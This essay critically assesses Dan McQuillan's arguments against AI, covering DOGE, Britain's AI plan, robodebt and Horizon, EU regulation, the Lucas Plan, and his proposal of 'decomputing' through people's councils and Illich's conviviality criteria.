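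He could be sceptical of superintelligence on better grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. A critic who takes that view can doubt that AI will take over without claiming that it is useless.

### DOGE and the "cyberattack from within"

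McQuillan expects governments to serve the AI industry and, increasingly, the far right. He saw President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) as confirmation. An executive order of 20 January 2025 created DOGE by renaming the US Digital Service, as Tech Policy Press' *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power* (2025) recounts. On 23 March, in the outlet's podcast interview *Is an Anti-Fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (2025), he discussed how to build collective power against authoritarian states and companies.

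McQuillan's detailed account of DOGE is in *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, an essay for the Berliner Gazette, where he describes a "cyberattack from within". A centralised, digitised state depends on secure passwords and on staff who follow orders, but neither protects it when staff are ordered to give an outsider full access. Hackers call this privilege escalation. Once the newcomers could read and change the personnel and payment systems, the experience of career officials counted for very little.

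DOGE then used AI to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. It wanted to get through all 76,000 within 30 days and had a tool ready by the second day. The tool was an ordinary language model with written instructions. These classed contracts for diversity programmes as "munchable", meaning fit for cancellation, and spared those that directly supported patient care. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported in June 2025 that the model received only the opening pages of each contract and sometimes wildly overstated the contract's value.

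McQuillan thinks a language model was wrong for the job because it doesn't understand how medical services depend on one another, and its errors partly support him. But a person chose to target diversity programmes and wrote that choice in plain English. DOGE's staff also gained access to the systems through orders from above, before the model read any contracts. AI gave them speed and, as he says, a smokescreen of modernisation. He concedes that officials had used the same kinds of data to track immigrants and cut off welfare long before DOGE. The episode therefore shows that AI is useful to people who want to dismantle an institution quickly, but it is weaker evidence that AI pushes politics in that direction.

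The people behind DOGE also had differing aims. A speaker in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026) described an essay about three political groups within DOGE that had never been close to power together. One group was financiers who wanted a leaner state to protect their returns. McQuillan's term "techno-fascist" covers all three groups, which obscures the possibility that they might fall out.

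### Labour's plan for Britain

In January 2025 Britain's Labour government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Critch and Luke's *What do we Know About Labour’s AI Policy, and will it Work?* lists the plan's commitments, which include expanding the country's computing capacity to twenty times its present level, a National Data Library and "AI Growth Zones" for data centres. Labour Together's *AI can transform the UK* welcomed the plan and says that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, accepted all fifty recommendations.

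In the Computer Weekly essay, McQuillan offered two explanations for Labour's enthusiasm for AI. The first was industry pressure. Google published its conditions for AI growth in Britain soon after the election. Labour then considered loosening copyright and classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, which lets ministers override local objections. The second was that Labour had lost its belief in socialism and needed something else that promised to change the world without upsetting powerful interests.

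The second explanation makes the first less necessary. A government desperate for growth would probably have wanted data centres even if Google had written nothing, and a tenth of the £63 billion promised at the government's investment summit was for them. He shows that ministers and Google wanted similar things, but not that Google got ministers to want them.

He expects the results to reach people through the welfare system. He wrote that Labour's mission for growth leaves it little tolerance for anyone it considers idle, including people who are ill or disabled, and that AI is good at the ranking needed to separate the deserving from the undeserving. He repeated the political criticism in conversation that year. Utrata told subscribers that she and McQuillan had discussed why the Starmer government was so obsessed with AI and how AI hides the decline of public services. Marx's notes for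 the Tech Won't Save Us episode *Decomputing For a Better Future w/ Dan McQuillan* link Labour's drive for data centres with its planning for water shortages.

McQuillan made a significant error when he wrote that the Greater London Authority had temporarily banned new housing in west London because data centres were using the electricity supply. In fact, the local grid was running out of capacity, and in 2022 the authority warned developers that new connections could take years. Data centres were a large part of the cause, so the example would have supported his argument without the claim of a ban.

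Much of his case against the plan doesn't depend on his views about fascism. *A critical appraisal of Labour's AI agenda*, in The Political Quarterly, concludes that AI may worsen regional inequality and create new environmental problems. In *Will Andy Burnham give local communities a voice in AI roll-out?*, published in July, Khan (2026) still complained that planning reform had served Big Tech, and asked Burnham, a Labour politician, to give residents a say.

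### Robodebt and Horizon

McQuillan cites two public scandals to support his warnings about welfare. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's robodebt scheme accused people of claiming too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone has no work for half the year and claims benefits, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Their yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system would wrongly record $1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits, and the person would then have to find old payslips to prove they had earned nothing in those fortnights.

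McQuillan wrote that Australia's robodebt scheme wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, but the real number was far higher. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them. McQuillan credits a grassroots campaign and "an eventual public inquiry" with stopping the scheme. If he means the royal commission, it began in 2022, almost three years after a court challenge forced the government to abandon the scheme's method of calculating debts.

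McQuillan compares current AI to Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office. He says both produce falsehoods while appearing to work properly, and he thinks AI could do this on a scale that would make Horizon look like "small beer". Horizon's faults made money appear to be missing from local branches, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran the branches or demanded that they repay the money. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that about 1,000 people had been convicted on Horizon evidence and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves.

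Neither robodebt nor Horizon used machine learning. Robodebt relied on simple division and Horizon was bookkeeping software with bugs, so they aren't evidence of how often neural networks make mistakes. They do show that institutions can do harm on a huge scale without any AI. McQuillan calls robodebt an algorithm, which is more careful than the expert quoted in RMIT's *UK's plan to become AI world leader is flawed*, who presents it as a trial of AI.

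These cases are much better evidence about institutions. Australian officials made claimants disprove a computer's calculation, and English courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. Institutions using a neural network would have the same habits. The network's decisions would also be harder to challenge, because a lawyer could explain robodebt's mistake to a judge in a minute, while a network may have no single faulty step to point to.

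McQuillan mentions a closer precedent in the same paragraph. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of families as childcare benefit cheats, and it used a risk model that learned from earlier cases. The Dutch data protection regulator found that one of the model's inputs was whether an applicant was a Dutch national. Strict repayment rules and prejudiced officials caused much of the harm here too, but this case at least involves the kind of technology he warns about.

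### Can regulation restrain it?

In the Berliner Gazette, McQuillan said it was fruitless to ask the authorities to follow their own rules on data centres, because Big Tech can rely on capturing both regulators and the state. He considered the European Union as committed to AI as Britain.

A delay to the EU's AI Act has since given his view some support. The Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, including the ones that worry him most, which public bodies use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

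But other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned certain kinds of social scoring, as well as predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime. The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban took effect this December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). McQuillan had listed non-consensual deepfake pornography among the harms that data centres make possible, and a fully captured regulator would probably not have banned these apps.

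The law also ended both of the scandals he cites, though very slowly. The Australian government had been sending people false debt notices for about four years when it gave up defending the debts in court. Some of the Post Office's victims had waited two decades when the Court of Appeal cleared the first large group, 39 people, in April 2021.

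## What does he propose instead of AI?

McQuillan wants people to be able to refuse an AI system before it harms them, instead of waiting years for a court to undo the damage. He called himself "a rejectionist or an abolitionist" on Tech Won't Save Us in March 2023, but added that he also had to say what the alternatives were.

He told Marx that he loves technology and is "not writing off computing", but thinks we already have more computing than we need and should "roll backwards". He thinks people could start at once, without decades of research, by taking apart what already exists and reassembling it around care, mutual aid and solidarity. He connects this with prefigurative politics, which means organising now in the way you want a future society to work.

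### The Lucas Plan

McQuillan's model comes from the 1970s. Lucas Aerospace, a British company that did about half its work for the military, announced job cuts in 1974. Shop stewards, the unions' workplace representatives, had already formed the Combine, a committee that spanned the company's sites. Tony Benn, the industry secretary, told them he couldn't nationalise the company but suggested they write their own plan for it.

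The Combine asked 180 outside organisations what it might make and got three replies, as a former member recalls in MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan*. It then sent the workforce questionnaires asking what socially useful products they could make with their existing skills and machines. The workers sent back 150 ideas, including heat pumps, wind turbines, hybrid engines and a bus that could also run on railway lines. They also wanted to make 40 per cent more kidney dialysis machines, which one site already produced.

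Management rejected the plan, saying that military aircraft were socially useful too, and refused to recognise the Combine as an official body. Labour ministers passed the matter to the trade unions, which became the main obstacle, according to *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017). One minister, Les Huckfield, thought a large switch to civilian work would take about five years and heavy investment, and might put workers at other firms out of a job.

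McQuillan told Marx that the workers had decided they no longer wanted to be an arms company. That was one motive, but the job cuts came first, and McLoughlin ranks disarmament below control over production among the Combine's aims. McQuillan concludes from the episode that "ordinary people can do it". They could certainly do the engineering, since hybrid cars and wind turbines are now common. But although the Combine had good designs, members at every site and a sympathetic cabinet minister, it couldn't make the company build anything.

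His current example is the GKN factory in Florence, which he described in *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, a 2024 article for the Scottish Left Review. Its workers occupied the plant when a hedge fund wanted to close it, and crowdfunded a switch from making axles to making cargo bikes and solar panels.

### How abolition became decomputing

By June 2024 McQuillan was calling his alternative decomputing. HOLO quotes him describing it at the Malmö workshop as "a logic for resisting datacentres". The abstract for his October talks at Essex and Turin presents it as combining degrowth and decolonialism. Degrowth is the view that rich economies should deliberately use less energy and fewer materials. He uses decolonialism to mean ending an arrangement in which poorer countries supply AI's minerals and low-paid data workers. The abstract for his Edinburgh talk, *Responsible AI means Decomputing*,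 defines decomputing most plainly: "To start with, decomputing means less computing".

McQuillan proposes four things, and a person could accept one without the others. He wants to stop construction of hyperscale data centres, the huge sites that companies like Google and Microsoft run. He wants less automation, especially in decisions about people. He wants communities to judge tools by conviviality, Ivan Illich's standard that a tool should extend what people can do for themselves and each other. He also wants people's councils, which are self-organised assemblies of workers, students or residents, to make those judgements.

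He puts data centres first because he thinks AI can't do without scale. Writing in the Berliner Gazette, McQuillan says the industry itself accepts that scaling is its only way forward. In the Scottish article he gives ChatGPT's size as 175 billion adjustable values and puts the computing needed for such models at around $10^{26}$ calculations. Those numbers don't belong together. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

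$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of adjustable values and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. The 175 billion figure belongs to GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, which OpenAI trained on about 300 billion fragments. That gives roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ calculations, some 300 times fewer than he implied.

Blocking new data centres would probably slow the industry down, but AI would still improve, because better training methods let companies get more out of the data centres they already have.

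McQuillan argues for less automation because people know things about their work that never reach a dataset, including how they adapt and cooperate to get a job done. He wants councils to start from this unwritten knowledge. In Computer Weekly, he gives the example of healthcare workers and patients challenging software that schedules work so tightly that nobody has time to talk.

### The university seminar

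McQuillan applied this to his own workplace in June 2025, in a Goldsmiths seminar called "The role of the University is to resist AI". He based the seminar on the ideas of Illich, the social critic who published *Tools for Conviviality* in 1973 and counted not only drills but also schools and road systems as tools.

Illich thought that a tool can grow past the point where it helps. His best-known example is the car. He added up the hours a typical American man spent driving, parking and earning the money to pay for the car, and got 1,600 a year. The man travelled 7,500 miles for those hours, which is under five miles an hour and little faster than walking.

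Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for a type of product that, whoever makes it, reshapes its surroundings so much that people can no longer meet the need in another way. In a city laid out for cars, for example, the shops are too far away to walk to. Generative AI would become a radical monopoly in a university if managers cut tutors' hours because students had a chatbot, since a student who disliked the chatbot would then have nobody to ask.

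Illich's remedy was counterfoil research, which means looking for early signs that a tool is turning harmful and designing better tools. McQuillan thinks universities should be doing this kind of research on AI, and he wants councils of staff and students to take part.

He recommends the Matrix of Convivial Technology as a method. Andrea Vetter developed it by studying German groups that made things like cargo bikes and composting toilets. The Matrix has five dimensions, which a group applies to each of four stages in a product's life: its materials, its production, its use and the infrastructure it needs. Each of the twenty boxes holds pairs of opposites, such as "alienating" against "useful", or "centralized" against "distributed".

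Suppose a staff-student council is considering software that comments on draft essays. The council compares a chatbot rented from a large company with a small open model run on the department's own server.

| Dimension and question | Rented chatbot | Small model on the department's server |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness: what does it bring about between people? | Students may stop showing drafts to tutors | The same risk |
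| Access: who can make it or use it? | Any student can use it, but few companies could build it | Any student can use it, and trained staff can run it |
| Adaptability: how independent is it? | The company can change or withdraw it | Staff can modify it and keep a version they like |
| Bio-interaction: how does it affect living things? | It needs a large data centre, with power and perhaps cooling water | It probably uses less power, but its chips also depend on mining |
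| Appropriateness: is the result worth the input here? | It depends on whether the essays improve | It depends, and the comments may be worse |

The local model looks better on adaptability and perhaps on access. To decide whether to have the software at all, though, the council needs to know what students would get without it, which neither column shows. If 200 students each submit two drafts and a tutor spends 20 minutes on each draft, the department needs about 133 hours of tutoring time. If it won't pay for those hours, refusing the software means students get no comments on their drafts.

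The council would also want to know whether students learn anything from the comments, since an essay can improve without its writer learning much. It could have some students revise with the software and others without it, then ask both groups to write a new essay without help.

A chatbot does surprisingly well on some of Illich's tests for a convivial tool. According to a summary by Hot or Cool, such a tool should require no specialist certificate, leave people free to decide whether to use it, and serve their purposes. Almost anyone can use a chatbot. Whether students can refuse one depends on the university, so a council could demand the right to refuse without banning chatbots.

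*Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context* (Meyers, 2024) applies the Matrix to a real use of machine learning, software that predicts from sensor readings when a factory machine will fail. The software might prevent leaks and waste, but it did badly because it is hard to understand, has environmental costs and relies on large infrastructure. Meyers also notes that most digital technology, including smartphones, would fail parts of the Matrix. Illich didn't require every tool in a good society to be convivial, only a healthy balance, and Meyers suggests making machine learning more open, less wasteful and more subject to workplace democracy.

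McQuillan wants councils to apply Illich's criteria in a "rigorous and militant" way, but that would rule out much of the computing he says he isn't writing off. If councils applied them as Illich intended, they could still allow some machine learning, which an abolitionist can't accept.

### AI as a symptom

McQuillan greatly expanded the programme in 2026. The title of his March webinar at Western University, "AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum", alludes to the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci, who wrote that morbid symptoms appear when an old order is dying and a new one cannot be born. In the abstract, McQuillan says the neoliberal world order and traditional male identity are breaking down. He describes AI as a fake solution to both, and the drive to scale it up as a symptom of a struggle over energy and of growing authoritarianism.

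McQuillan posted the accompanying paper, *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, on 8 March and a revised version on 7 April. In the abstract, he calls the construction of data centres "aggressive and misogynist technopolitics". He also rejects digital sovereignty, the idea that countries should own their AI systems instead of renting them from American companies, because he thinks it helps the far right. He had already said in the Berliner Gazette that European nationalists were happy to back sovereign technology.

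McQuillan now includes the "re-socialisation" of all of society's energy and water in decomputing. Two years earlier, in Malmö, he had spoken of constraining computing. Common ownership wouldn't by itself keep data centres out. The French state took full control of the electricity company EDF in 2023, and by February 2025 EDF was offering its own land to data-centre developers. McQuillan would presumably reply that he means a commons run by communities, not a state company. But a community can also want the tax revenue from a data centre, and it isn't clear how a staff-student council would get from refusing an essay tool to running a reservoir.

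The symptom theory is also hard to test, because building more data centres counts as a symptom of the crisis and a collapse in investment presumably would too. The case against a particular data centre is stronger without this theory, since residents can measure the centre's water use and noise without agreeing on Gramsci's ideas.

### Who would enforce a refusal?

Andrus and tang complained in 2022 that the book's way forward was vague, and McQuillan has since supplied a method and places to use it. He has said much less about power. In the abstract for his July 2025 lecture in Siegen, he admits that decomputing will need "the counter-power of collectively organised resistance", and in the Scottish article he concedes that challenging AI won't be easy. He also argues in the article that the exact path to change is too complex to know, so people should act on their values at each step and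 expect imperfect results. That is sensible advice for a council, but it doesn't cover what to do when management ignores the council, as management at Lucas did.

McQuillan does give one example of successful resistance. In Computer Weekly, he recalls 17-year-olds who walked out over an online learning platform that Facebook had helped to develop. He sets the story in California, but the walkout was at a school in Brooklyn in 2018. The school then dropped the platform for its older students and kept it for the younger ones. The students had no formal authority, but the school couldn't easily teach a class that had left the building. Lecturers who mark essays and nurses who run wards have similar leverage, but benefit claimants, the people McQuillan worries about most, have almost none.

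It is also unclear what happens if a council approves AI. The Scottish article describes councils as a way of generating difficult questions, but in the Berliner Gazette he says they "collectivize the refusal of AI", which assumes they will refuse it. Many students already use chatbots, and some would vote to keep them. In a talk at MayDay Rooms in November 2025, Galanos (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) described critics as swinging between participation, which tries to reshape a technology by including more people, and abolition. McQuillan wants the democracy of participation but also wants AI abolished. He can't guarantee both, and he hasn't said which he would give up.

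### What would people lose?

McQuillan replied to Marx that we have more computing than we need, but he didn't say what he would keep. Data centres that serve AI also store hospital records and carry video calls, so residents who block one can't be sure they are blocking only AI. He cites the disability movement as a model because it understands how tools can increase a person's autonomy. Many deaf people use automatic captions and many blind people use software that describes images, and both tools rely on machine learning. They are excellent tools by the standard of conviviality, so a council that took that standard seriously would have to protect them.

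McQuillan has a better reply to the objection that human officials may be no kinder than software. He never claimed they were, and he wants to replace distant decision-making, whether by people or software. In an earlier book chapter, he wrote that AI works "exactly like bureaucracy", because both are presented as neutral on the grounds that they keep their distance from the people they judge. In a 2022 extract from the book, published in Logic, he adds that AI can exclude people while remaining opaque, which leaves them in something like a state of exception, where the law's usual protections lapse.

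But neighbours don't always treat each other kindly. Before 1834, English parishes handled poor relief, often through ratepayers who knew the applicants, and they regularly sent poor people back to their home parishes to avoid the cost. A council of neighbours could treat a migrant or an unpopular family much the same way. In the Western abstract, McQuillan asks for "care without categorisations", which would prevent this, but any benefit for people who are ill requires someone to decide who is ill. The main way to avoid sorting people is to pay everyone, and a government could do that with or without AI.

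### Refusals he had no part in

In November 2026, American voters opposed data centres in local ballots. These votes are the best evidence so far that the first part of decomputing can succeed. They also count against the sense of inevitability McQuillan calls AI realism, because voters had a choice and used it. The votes were local and direct, as he recommends, but they were held in official elections. He had called it fruitless to ask the authorities to follow their own rules, yet residents used those rules to vote against data centres.

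The voters' reasons were probably narrower than his. Opponents of data centres usually cite utility bills, water use and pollution, and someone who votes against a data centre for those reasons may still use ChatGPT. Some projects are so large that self-interest is enough reason to oppose them. The Stratos Project in rural Utah would use about 9 gigawatts, twice what the whole state uses now, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*.

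A developer that loses in one county can also try the next. Tsui and Martin (2026), in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance*, consider the extreme case of data centres in space, where no neighbours would object. They conclude that resistance based only on nearby harms is too limited and that a wider movement is needed. McQuillan would agree, but a wider movement has to persuade people whose own bills haven't gone up.

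Schools have also limited AI use. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on its school networks in December 2022, and New York City did the same in January 2023. Both announced new limits on student use in September 2026. They are the two largest school districts in the United States, so their decisions make it harder for any university to claim it has no choice.

But school districts made these decisions, not people's councils. A district can also reverse them, as New York did in May 2023 when it dropped its first block after about four months. The districts could act because they already run the schools, whereas the Lucas workers never had that authority over their factories.
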